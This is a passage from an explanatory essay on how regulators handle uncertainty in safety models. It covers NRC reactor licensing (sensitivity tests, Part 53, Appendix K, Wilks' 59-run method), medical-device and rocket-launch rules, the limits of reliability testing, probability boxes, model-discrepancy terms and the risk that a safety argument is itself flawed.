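The owner can instead offer a compensatory measure, which is an extra protection that offsets the added risk. For example, a portable pump that operators connect by hand might fail one time in ten. Adding the pump would then cut the increase in risk to a tenth, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ under the rival seal model, and the change would pass whichever model is right. The reviewer would still have to check that the operators have time to connect the pump. Similarly, Drouin and colleagues note that a fire watch, in which a person patrols for fires, can help with a slow-growing fire but is useless against a sudden high-energy electrical fault.

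The reviewer can reject the request if the owner cannot narrow it, improve the evidence or add protection. But a failed sensitivity test does not require the reviewer to reject it.

The reviewer could also weight each model by its probability of being right and average the predicted increases. If the rival model has weight w, the average increase is (5 + 15w) × 10⁻⁶, which stays below 10⁻⁵ as long as w is less than one third. NRC analysts do not usually do this, although they have in some large studies of severe accidents and earthquakes. Without weights, nobody has to invent a probability for the rival model, but the outcome depends heavily on which alternatives the owner and the reviewer consider credible. A rival that specialists think has a 5 per cent chance of being right can then delay an application as much as one with a 50 per cent chance.

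The procedure also gives the owner several chances to improve a bad result. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, analyzed a hypothetical request to let a cooling system stay out of service for seven days instead of three. The first results suggested that the change could exceed the guidelines. The analysts then removed some of the fire model's caution that had been shown to be excessive and added compensatory measures, and the change met the guidelines. Each correction may be justified, but an owner whose result is too high has a strong reason to look for excess caution and little reason to look for optimism, so the reviewer has to look for optimism instead.

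### What happens to omissions nobody knows about

None of the four steps estimates the risk from a failure mechanism that nobody has thought of. Screening needs a named hazard, and a sensitivity test needs an alternative assumption. The 5 × 10⁻⁶ in the example therefore covers only the accidents in the model. Drouin and colleagues rely on defence in depth, safety margins and monitoring to deal with the others.

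**Defence in depth** works because a second barrier may still hold when the first fails for a reason nobody foresaw. Suppose two barriers each fail once in 100 demands. If they fail independently, both fail once in 10,000. If an unknown flaw disables the first barrier, the second still stops 99 accidents out of 100. But if the same flaw affects both, perhaps because they share a faulty part, the second barrier adds nothing. So defence in depth depends on the barriers being independent, and an unknown mechanism may link their failures.

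**A safety margin** protects against any error smaller than the margin, whatever the cause. In the river case, suppose the chemical starts to harm people at 40 micrograms per litre. The predicted concentration is 4.3, so the true concentration could be nine times higher without harming anyone. The plume along the bank, at 12.9, would exceed the legal limit of 10 but wouldn't make anyone ill. The margin is less useful if the chemical turns into something more poisonous in the river mud, because the figure of 40 applies only to the original chemical.

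**Monitoring** can reveal an error after the permit is granted. Water samples at the town's intake would show the plume soon after the plant opened, but they would miss the poisonous compound unless somebody tested for it. Reactor owners can't wait to count core damage accidents, so they monitor the equipment instead. For example, the NRC lets plants relax some quality requirements for less important components, although no accepted model predicts how much less reliable those components will become. The owner assumes their failure rate will rise by a chosen factor, shows that this would have little effect on risk, and then keeps records to check that the actual increase stays below that factor. This works only if the plant produces enough data to detect a problem in time.

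Nobody can calculate whether these protections are enough, because that would require estimating what is unknown. The NRC can check that they exist and that they do not share an obvious weakness. This policy is reasonable, but it does not make the calculated core damage frequency an upper limit on the real one.

### Medical devices and rocket launches

US medical device regulators use a different method to decide how much evidence they want. The engineering society ASME published its V&V 40 standard for computer models of medical devices in 2018, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar approach in guidance finalised in 2023. The applicant first states the question the model will help answer. The applicant then rates the model's influence, meaning how much the decision depends on it compared with other evidence, and the consequence of a wrong decision for patients. The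 higher the two ratings, the stronger the evidence for the model has to be.

A manufacturer might use a computer model to predict the stresses in an artificial hip. If it also tests every size of the hip in a laboratory, the model has little influence on the decision, and modest evidence of its accuracy may be enough. If the model replaces those tests, and a broken implant would mean more surgery, the manufacturer needs much better evidence, such as close agreement between the model's predictions and measurements on real implants.

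The manufacturer can set this standard before anyone runs the model, so a reassuring result does not lower it. This avoids the circularity in the NRC's regimes. But a reviewer cannot tell from influence and consequence alone that a result just under the limit is more fragile than one far below it, so the two approaches would work well together.

For commercial rocket launches, the Federal Aviation Administration requires a safety analysis that accounts for "all known sources of uncertainty" (14 CFR 450.115). The analysis must show, among other things, that the expected number of public casualties is no more than 1 in 10,000 per launch. Because the requirement covers only known sources, it leaves out mechanisms nobody has thought of, as NUREG-1855 does. A companion provision helps a little by requiring the operator's method to give results that are consistent with past mishaps, tests or other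 valid benchmarks, or more cautious than them. Rockets fail often enough to make this a useful check, whereas reactor owners have very few core damage accidents to compare their models with.

### What Part 53 keeps and changes

NUREG-1855 is based on experience with light-water reactors and warns that its numerical screening criteria may not suit other designs. In March 2026 the NRC completed Part 53, a set of licensing rules for any type of commercial fission reactor. It took effect on 29 April 2026, and applicants can still use the older rules in Parts 50 and 52 instead.

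Part 53 keeps a fixed limit on radiation dose for design-basis accidents, which a plant's main safety equipment must be able to handle. One part of the limit is 25 rem over two hours near the plant, according to *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. For other accidents, the applicant must show an appropriate level of safety using "comprehensive risk metrics" that the NRC accepts. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that applicants propose these metrics and the related targets themselves. The fixed dose limit addresses part of White's concern about self-chosen measures.

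Part 53 lets applicants propose the metric, which makes the review harder in one respect. Staff have to decide whether the proposed limit is sensible before they can judge whether a result is close to it, a step they don't need under Regulatory Guide 1.174.

Campbell describes probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) as largely complementary under the older rules but central under Part 53, where it affects emergency planning, security and the classification of equipment. However, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Analysis requirements* for Part 53 allow "other systematic risk evaluations" in place of a PRA or alongside one, so the developer of a simple reactor may be able to avoid a full PRA. Applicants are also expected to cover risks from new fuels and coolants, for which there is much less operating experience.

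The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense in depth* provision still requires defence in depth, which must compensate for uncertainties, including those in "the state of knowledge and modeling capabilities". For accidents outside the design basis, the safety analysis may not rely exclusively on one engineered feature, human action or procedure, "no matter how robust".

But applicants have more freedom in how they provide it. Part 53 omits the general design criteria, a list of requirements written for light-water reactors. Morgan Lewis adds that an applicant does not have to design for single failures if other measures, which can include inherent characteristics of the reactor, provide defence in depth. Designing for single failures means making sure a safety function still works if any one component fails, and engineers can do this without knowing why the component might fail. An inherent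 characteristic, such as a reaction that slows as the fuel heats up, does not rely on a pump or valve that could break. But engineers can misjudge how strong the effect will be in an accident, so relying on it moves some of the risk from equipment failure to model uncertainty.

Supporters of Part 53 mostly argue that the older rules fit new designs badly. The NRC (2026) expects Part 53 to reduce duplicated reviews and end the need for exemptions from rules written for light-water reactors. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, says the new rule will let new reactors "safely move faster from concept to construction". Shuting Pomerleau of the American Action Forum, a US think tank, praises the rule's flexibility in Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026). The argument about exemptions is strong, because a rule about water-cooled fuel may be irrelevant to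 a reactor cooled by molten salt. But it does not show that staff can judge a new reactor's risk model as reliably as a familiar one.

Critics have focused on how fast the NRC is carrying out its wider overhaul and on whether its reviews will stay independent. These objections also matter for Part 53, because its flexible rules leave more to the staff's judgement.

### NRC rules since Part 53

The overhaul follows Executive Order 14300, signed by President Trump in May 2025, which required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. On 1 July 2026 the agency proposed changes to its rules, including Parts 50, 52 and 53. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that safety assessments would focus on "credible, realistic risks", and that Nieh hoped to have a final rule ready for the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Dropping far-fetched accidents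 would save effort and might stop them from distracting reviewers. But designing for events worse than anyone expects also gives accidental protection against unknown mechanisms, and the change would remove some of that protection.

The NRC has also proposed Part 57, for very small reactors. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026) explains that an applicant would have to show that an accident would expose someone at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem. The applicant could use a conservative bounding analysis or a more realistic one that leaves out physically unrealistic assumptions. The reactor could also contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium, which the NRC describes as additional defence in depth. This limit is attractive because it reduces the amount of material that could escape in any accident, and it does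 not depend on the accident model.

In late 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences reuse test data and analyses from reactors demonstrated by the US energy and defence departments. Test data from a working reactor can remove errors that modelling alone cannot, if the commercial plant is similar enough. Applicants must therefore identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, was sceptical of the rule. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that opponents feared some of the data might be classified and the demonstration reactors might have met different standards for risk and containment. The NRC replied that it would still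 review every application independently and that its safety requirements had not changed.

Whether the NRC can do so depends on its staff. In a congressional hearing in May 2026, NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell said that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks", and FedScoop reports that the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. The agency also has less time. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes a final rule, published on 3 November 2026, that sets strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents contest a licence. The Vanguard USA, a small news site, reports in *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) that the NRC narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards the same month. If that is right, the NRC will hear less from the panel whose 2003 advice led to NUREG-1855, just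 as it starts to receive risk models for reactors that nobody has operated commercially.

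## Which errors can be bounded by calculation?

A reviewer can test a model against the alternatives that somebody proposes. Applicants often want to go further and show that the true value cannot exceed a certain figure, or will exceed it only with a small, stated probability. Engineers and statisticians have several ways to calculate such a bound. The mathematics is sound in every case, so the questions for each method are what the analyst has to assume and which errors it leaves out.

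### Pessimistic assumptions: Appendix K

US reactor rules contain a detailed example of a bounding analysis. If a large pipe breaks, a water-cooled reactor loses its coolant. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, which sits inside thin zirconium-alloy tubes called cladding. Emergency pumps have to flood the core before the cladding gets so hot that it reacts with the steam and turns brittle. The owner calculates the peak cladding temperature, because measuring it would mean breaking the main pipe of a working plant. Under the eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, the calculated peak must not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). The rule also limits how much of the cladding oxidises and how much hydrogen forms.

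When the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted these criteria in 1974, engineers were very unsure how well emergency cooling would work. The agency dealt with the doubt by prescribing pessimistic assumptions, which now stand in eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*. Among them are these:

- The reactor has been running at 102 per cent of its licensed power.
- The decay of fission products gives off 1.2 times as much heat as a draft standard of 1971 predicts.
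- The cladding reacts with steam at a rate given by a 1962 equation, and never runs short of steam.
- The most damaging single failure in the emergency cooling equipment has already happened.

According to an NRC document on decay heat, there are about 40 such features, some required and others only acceptable. If each one raises the calculated temperature, and the equations connecting them are sound, the real peak temperature will be lower than the calculated peak. The analyst doesn't need probabilities, and a reviewer can check each assumption.

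The result does not show how much lower the real peak would be. If an analyst sets five independent inputs to values that each have a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded, the chance that all five are exceeded together is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. That combination is far more cautious than anyone deliberately chose. The NRC explained in the Federal Register (1988) that research had shown real cladding temperatures would be much lower than those calculated under Appendix K.

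It can also be hard to know which assumption is the pessimistic one. Low pressure in the containment, the building around the reactor, slows the flooding of the core, so Appendix K requires the analyst to assume that every system for lowering that pressure is working. Calculating whether the building would burst requires the opposite assumption, because high pressure is then the danger. Using the same low pressure for both calculations would understate the risk of bursting. For some inputs, the analyst can't know in advance which assumption is worse, so Appendix K requires trying both. For example, the coolant pumps may jam or spin freely after the break, and the analyst has to use whichever gives the hotter cladding.

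Pessimism about the worst accident can also mislead people preparing for a more likely one, because operators need to know what will probably happen and when. Small pipe breaks are more probable than large ones, but they do not determine the peak temperature, so a plant can pass the test with a poor model of them. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC's action plan called on the industry to make its small-break models more realistic. The agency also warned in the Federal Register that overly conservative calculations could lead to worse cooling systems and operating procedures.

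A calculation that is cautious overall can contain an optimistic part. Appendix K originally accepted the Dougall-Rohsenow formula for calculating how much heat passes from the cladding to the surrounding steam and water. Later research showed that under some conditions the formula overstates this heat transfer, which makes the cladding look cooler than it would be. The NRC removed the formula from the list of acceptable ones but let owners who already used it continue, because comparisons with its own realistic codes showed that their models were still very cautious overall. Owners lose this permission if they make changes that lower the calculated peak temperature by 50 °F or more. The decision was reasonable, but the guarantee now depended on the realistic codes being right about the total, rather than on each assumption being pessimistic.

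The NRC requires owners to report within 30 days if the errors and changes in a model add up to more than 50 °F, ignoring sign. Errors of +60 °F and −55 °F therefore count as 115 °F, although together they change the calculated temperature by only 5 °F. One commenter wanted offsetting errors to cancel, but the NRC refused because it wanted to know about serious deficiencies even when the net effect was small.

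When a margin is known to be large, there is pressure to use it. One commenter on the 1988 amendment thought the change illegal because it was based on cost savings and there was nothing wrong with large conservatisms. The NRC replied that safety factors exist to cover uncertainty and should shrink as the uncertainty does, and that money spent on needless margin could improve safety elsewhere. It expected some reactors to raise their power as a result, and its staff calculated that a 5 per cent increase would have a negligible effect on risk. NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) let owners reduce the 2 per cent power margin as well, and the current rule allows this if the owner shows that the lower figure still covers instrument error. The NRC's argument is sound for the errors that had been studied, but the old margin also covered errors that nobody had studied,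 and research on heat transfer cannot show how much margin those errors required.

### Best estimate plus uncertainty: why 59 runs?

Since the 1988 amendment, owners may instead use a realistic model of the accident, provided they estimate the uncertainty in the result and show "a high level of probability" that the plant stays within the limits. Engineers call this best estimate plus uncertainty. The NRC accepts the 95th percentile of the calculated temperature as high enough. At the time of the amendment, it conceded that the calculations were too complex for anyone to work out this probability with full mathematical rigour, and it asked owners to state their simplifying assumptions. German engineers use a similar test, which Kloos and Pointner (2016) give in *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* as a peak temperature below 1,200 °C with at least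 95 per cent probability.

The analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, draws one value for each input at random, and runs the code. Repeating this many times gives a spread of peak temperatures. A single run took a long time when the method came into use, so analysts wanted to do no more runs than necessary. A formula named after the statistician Samuel Wilks gives the minimum number needed.

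Call the true 95th percentile of the code's output T. Each run has a 95 per cent chance of coming out below T. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them come out below T is 0.95ⁿ. So the chance that the hottest run is at or above T is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, and the analyst wants this to be at least 95 per cent:

1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95

With 58 runs the left side is 0.949, just below 0.95, and with 59 it is 0.952. An analyst who does 59 runs can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the hottest result is no lower than the 95th percentile. The industry calls this a 95/95 result. The first 95 is the percentile in the spread of possible accidents, and the second is the confidence level, which accounts for chance in which accidents were sampled.

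The number 59 does not depend on how many inputs are uncertain or on the shape of the output's distribution. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation.

The estimate from so few runs is usually too high. *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, Idaho National Laboratory, 2017) tested the formula on distributions with known percentiles. For a normal distribution, the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, but 59 runs put it at 2.313. If the mean peak temperature were 1,000 °C and the standard deviation 50 °C, the estimate would be 1,116 °C instead of the correct 1,082 °C. More runs reduce the excess. With 93 runs, the analyst can use the second-hottest result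 with the same confidence, and *Rank statistics and bootstrap* recommends some hundreds of runs now that computing is cheap.

The confidence also depends on the applicant honestly reporting how many runs it did. The highest result in one set of 59 runs has about a 5 per cent chance of falling below the 95th percentile. An applicant who does three sets and submits the one with the lowest maximum temperature has about a 14 per cent chance of submitting a figure that is too low, and the submission would look the same as one based on a single set. A regulator can prevent this by having the applicant fix the number of runs beforehand.

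Suppose an applicant has done everything properly, and the hottest of its 59 runs is 1,120 °C, 84 degrees below the limit of 1,204 °C. If the code contains a formula that overstates heat transfer, as Dougall-Rohsenow can, and every run comes out 100 degrees too cool, the hottest run should have been 1,220 °C, and the plant fails. Doing 59,000 runs would not help, because they would all use the same heat-transfer formula, and Wilks' formula accounts only for the inputs that vary between runs.

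*Non-Parametric Order Statistics* argues that the method still gives robust assurance when the code is imperfect. That is defensible if the analysts have measured the code's error against experiments and included it among the quantities they vary. The rule does require such comparisons. The protection against a shared error then comes from the experiments and is limited by how closely they resemble the accident.

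The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let owners make some changes to their calculation methods without prior NRC review if they run an acceptable programme for checking their models and quantifying the uncertainty. Nieh, the agency's chairman, said that the wider package would strip out "unnecessary conservatism", according to POWER. Owners know their codes well, and a standing programme may catch errors that an occasional review would miss. But a shared error leaves no trace in the submitted runs, so an outsider with a different code is best placed to find it. The NRC wrote in 1988 that independent analysis with independent methods was the most effective way to review a new method.

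### How much can a record without failures prove?

Wilks' formula is a special case of a simpler calculation. Suppose a system has gone through n independent trials without failing, and each trial has the same unknown chance p of failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If p were above this bound, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 per cent. For large n the bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Wilks' 59 runs are an example of the same calculation, with "failure" defined as a run above the reported maximum.

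| Trials without a failure | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 59 | 1 in 20 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

Halving the bound takes twice as many trials, so testing cannot show very low failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines software that controls aircraft and reactors. Designers of such systems have aimed at a failure probability of around one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, or about 10 billion hours between failures on average. A tester running one copy of the system would wait, on average, more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the wait would still be 114 years. Showing that the system meets the target with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 billion hours of testing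 without a failure.

Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to project how software improves as programmers fix its faults. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the removal of the first bug to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a trend and assumed that it would continue perfectly, far beyond any data. On that assumption, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs from a flight-control system handling ten inputs a second to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

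Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They found that someone with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for some time without failing should give it about an even chance of running that long again without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore justifies only about 50% confidence in another thousand, and far less in a billion. Anyone more confident than that must be relying on something other than the test. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, but also recognises how hard it is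 to show ultra-high reliability that way.

The argument applies to very low failure rates and to systems that work continuously, not to a shutdown system that has to act only occasionally. If such a system is allowed to fail once in 10,000 demands, 30,000 tests without a failure are enough, and a computer may be able to run those in days. Butler and Finelli likewise calculated that, at a tenth of a second per test, testing would take 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that receives one input a month. They treated such slow systems as outside the scope of their paper and warned that each test usually takes longer on a slower system.

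Even when enough trials are feasible, they give a valid bound only if the tests resemble real use, including how often each kind of case occurs, and testers notice every failure. The system also has to stay unchanged after testing, since a repair can introduce a new fault. The same conditions apply to AI models.

### Inputs whose distribution nobody knows

The method of 59 runs requires a probability distribution for every input, but sometimes the analyst has only a range. In the river case, laboratory tests put the chemical's decay rate between 0.1 and 0.5 per day without showing which values in that range are more likely. Treating them all as equally likely would be making a claim about the chemical that no test supports.

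To avoid the claim, the analyst can use an interval. The analyst calculates the concentration at both ends of the range and reports that it lies between the two results. A probability box, or p-box, extends the idea to problems where some inputs have known distributions and others do not. Its two curves give the lowest and highest probability, consistent with what the analyst knows, that the result falls below each value.

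Suppose gauge records show that the river's flow drops below 1.05 cubic metres per second in 8 per cent of years, and below 0.70 in 1 per cent. If the chemical decays at 0.1 per day and the travel time stays at one day, the concentration at the town's intake exceeds the limit of 10 micrograms per litre whenever the flow is below 1.05. If it decays at 0.5 per day, the concentration exceeds the limit only when the flow is below 0.70. The chance of a breach in any year is therefore between 1 and 8 per cent. If the analyst had chosen a distribution for the decay rate without evidence, the result would have been a single figure within that range, and readers could not have told how much it depended on that choice.

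Whether such a range is useful depends on the regulator's criterion. If the regulator tolerates a 10 per cent chance of a breach each year, the plant passes whatever the decay rate is, and if it tolerates only half a per cent, the plant fails. At 5 per cent, the outcome depends on the decay rate, so the company could settle the matter by measuring it.

The bounds widen quickly as the analyst knows less. If the analyst knew only that the concentration averages 4.3, and not how it varies, the limit could be broken up to 43 per cent of the time. Including the dispute about mixing widens the range for the chance of a breach in a year to between 1 and almost 100 per cent, which is nearly useless. The range is this wide because a plume along the bank breaks the limit even at the normal dry-weather flow.

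Analysts can also drop the assumption that failures are independent. If two barriers each fail once in 100 demands, they fail together at most once in 100 demands and possibly never, whereas assuming independence gives a rate of once in 10,000. Designers of critical software have hoped to achieve extreme reliability by having separate teams write versions of the same program, which then vote on the output. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can show by experiment that such versions fail independently at the very low rates that matter, because the experiment would take as long as the tests it was supposed to replace. An applicant who gives up the assumption loses most of the calculated benefit of the extra versions.

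Results like these are vague because the evidence is vague, and some engineers will find them too vague to use. Narrowing the range would require either more measurements or an assumption. A p-box can also be too narrow, because its edges come from the analyst's ranges. If the real effluent decays at 0.05 per day, or some of the chemical comes back out of the mud, the true probability may lie outside the box.

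### A term for the model's own error

All the methods so far take the equations as given. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed to treat the model's error as one more unknown. In a simplified form, they write each observation as

y = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here η is the model, x the conditions of the observation, θ the model's unknown parameters and ε the measurement error. The new term, δ, is the discrepancy between reality and the model when the parameters have their true values. Its shape is unknown, so the analyst starts by assuming a smooth curve of a certain typical size, usually centred on zero, and then adjusts it using the data.

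In *Learning about Physical Parameters*, Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014) examined what this achieves, using an imaginary machine that loses some of its output to friction. Their model leaves out the friction and treats output as proportional to effort. To use simpler numbers than theirs, suppose the true output is 0.6x − 0.02x², where x is the effort. At efforts of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the machine delivers 0.58, 1.12, 1.62 and 2.08.

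An analyst who ignores the discrepancy fits a straight line through the origin and gets an efficiency of 0.53, when the true value is 0.6. Further measurements at efforts between 1 and 4 make the analyst more certain of roughly the same wrong number. At an effort of 10, the line predicts 5.3, but the machine delivers 4.0.

Adding δ makes the predictions accurate within the range of the measurements. But the data cannot separate the efficiency from the discrepancy, because an efficiency of 0.6 with a growing loss fits as well as an efficiency of 0.53 with small corrections. Outside the range, the measurements no longer constrain δ, and it drifts back towards zero. The prediction at an effort of 10 is then between about 5.3 and 6.0, depending on the efficiency, so it may be even worse than without δ. The uncertainty band around it is wider, but the width comes from the assumed typical size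 of δ. Friction takes away at most 0.32 in the measured range and 2.0 at an effort of 10, so a band based on the measurements could easily be too narrow.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only when they included realistic knowledge about the discrepancy between the model and reality. For instance, they specified that friction causes no loss at zero effort and more loss as effort rises. They give theoretical arguments that the difficulty is general. A discrepancy term will not make extrapolation safe without real prior knowledge of how the model goes wrong.

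This is a problem for licensing, where the prediction that matters is usually an extrapolation. Analysts may have to use data from an ordinary summer to predict conditions in a drought, or a few decades of measurements to predict how a repository will behave over its lifetime. The method does require the analyst to state how the model's error is likely to behave outside the range of the data, and a reviewer can then ask for the physical reason. There is a good reason in the case of friction, but the analyst may have only a preference for smooth curves when the prediction is about a rock formation over a hundred thousand years.

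### Assumptions the calculation cannot test

Each of these bounds depends on assumptions that the calculation producing it cannot test. Analysts can sometimes turn an assumption into an input, but this requires another assumption. The code that predicts temperatures 100 degrees too low is an example. An analyst who suspects the error can add a discrepancy term and estimate its size from experiments. Many of those experiments use equipment much smaller than a reactor, so the analyst must then assume that the error is the same at full size.

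A measurement can help bound a model's error. In 1988 one commenter objected that the NRC had no full-scale data on how much emergency cooling water escapes through a broken pipe without reaching the core. The agency could answer that one full-scale test was complete and had shown more margin than the small tests suggested. More calculation could not have supplied that evidence.

The acceptance criterion is an assumption too. The limits on cladding temperature and oxidation are meant to keep the core in a shape that water can cool. US plant owners now want to use more highly enriched fuel and leave it in the reactor for longer. According to *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis (2026)*, a central worry is that in a loss-of-coolant accident such fuel may break into fragments, shift inside the cladding and escape from it. Even a perfect calculation of the peak temperature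 could miss this. The NRC has been slow to settle new criteria. Its staff sent the commissioners a draft final rule on emergency cooling and cladding in 2016, and the commissioners returned it in April 2024 (NRC, 2025). The July 2026 proposal would address fragmentation as part of new rules for highly enriched fuel.

A 95/95 result describes what the code would produce if the analyst ran it indefinitely with the chosen distributions. It does not mean that the reactor has a 95 per cent chance of staying below 1,204 °C in an accident, still less of being safe. To estimate either probability for the reactor, the analyst also needs the probability that the code, the distributions and the criterion are right, which has to come from evidence outside the calculation.

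## How is error outside the model estimated?

There is little evidence about how likely a calculation is to be wrong, because most licensed plants never have the accident that would test the model. Researchers have worked out the consequences of assigning a probability to such an error, and regulators have developed procedures for asking specialists to estimate that probability.

### A flawed argument for a tiny risk

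Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of catastrophe only if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The report supplies P(X|A) and nothing else. Its reader has to supply the rest.

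Say the argument looks very solid, so the reader puts the chance of a serious flaw at one in a thousand. The reader also thinks a catastrophe unlikely even if there is a flaw, and gives that one in a thousand as well. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. If the analysts refined their model until it gave one in a trillion, the total would still be one in a million.

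A guess of one in a thousand for the chance of a flaw can be compared with error rates in other work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal got the scrutiny that the top journals get. Retractions cover only serious flaws that somebody notices, so the real rate is probably higher. People often make mistakes in simple arithmetic too. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11 per cent of the statistical results. A licensing analysis that NRC staff have audited should be less prone to error, but nobody has measured by how much.

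Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left reactions involving lithium-7 out of their model, an error a reviewer might have caught. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactive heating, so no reviewer at the time could have caught the mistake.

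The probability of harm given a flaw, P(X|not A), is even harder to estimate. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a US particle accelerator, started up, physicists calculated that the chance of it creating a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert the whole planet, was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, and an error rate of only one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere. The argument did contain a mistake. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet that survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this after the machine had been running for five years. Their new bound was one in a trillion per year, lower than the original, so the conclusion held despite the flaw.

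The total depends heavily on P(X|not A). With the same one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the total is 2 in a billion if P(X|not A) is one in a million, and one in 10,000 if it is one in ten. Ord and colleagues admit that for accelerators "we really have very little idea" what the value is. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny estimate can't be taken at face value than for producing a better one. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist cited probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the larger accelerator near Geneva. To keep the total that low with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, P(X|not A) would have to be below 10⁻³⁷, and no evidence could support that.

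The objection that extra uncertainty could lower a risk as easily as raise it applies to a risk of 50 per cent, but not to an estimate of one in a billion, which has almost no room to fall. Another objection is that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that harmless either. Ord and colleagues reply that with no plausible mechanism for harm, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel.

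A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The black-hole assessment for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments. The first was that black holes should decay at once. The second was that if they didn't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have revealed any danger. The third was that even if both of these arguments failed, long-lived dense stars show that any such black hole would grow too slowly to matter. As with safety barriers, the benefit shrinks if all the arguments depend on the same mistaken belief.

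For most licences the correction is smaller than a factor of a thousand. Suppose a plant's PRA gives a core damage frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something that would raise it to 10⁻³. The expected frequency is then about 4 × 10⁻⁵, a third higher than the PRA's figure.

### What does 99 per cent confidence support?

British regulators met the same problem in the early 1990s, when they licensed the Sizewell B reactor. Software ran its main protection system, and the original safety case required that system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that once in 1,000 was enough, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler backup system, and the regulators accepted the weaker claim. Part of the reasoning seems to have been that if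 engineers are fairly confident of one in 10,000, then one in 1,000 is cautious enough for everyone to treat as true.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, worked out when that step is legitimate. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that the probability of failure on demand is below y, and will say nothing more. In the worst case that fits this statement, the probability is exactly y if the expert is right, and the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

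y(1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy

This is the formula of Ord and colleagues with P(X|not A) set to 1. If an expert is 99 per cent confident in a probability of one in 10,000, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.0001 − 0.000001, which is about 0.0101, or one in 99.

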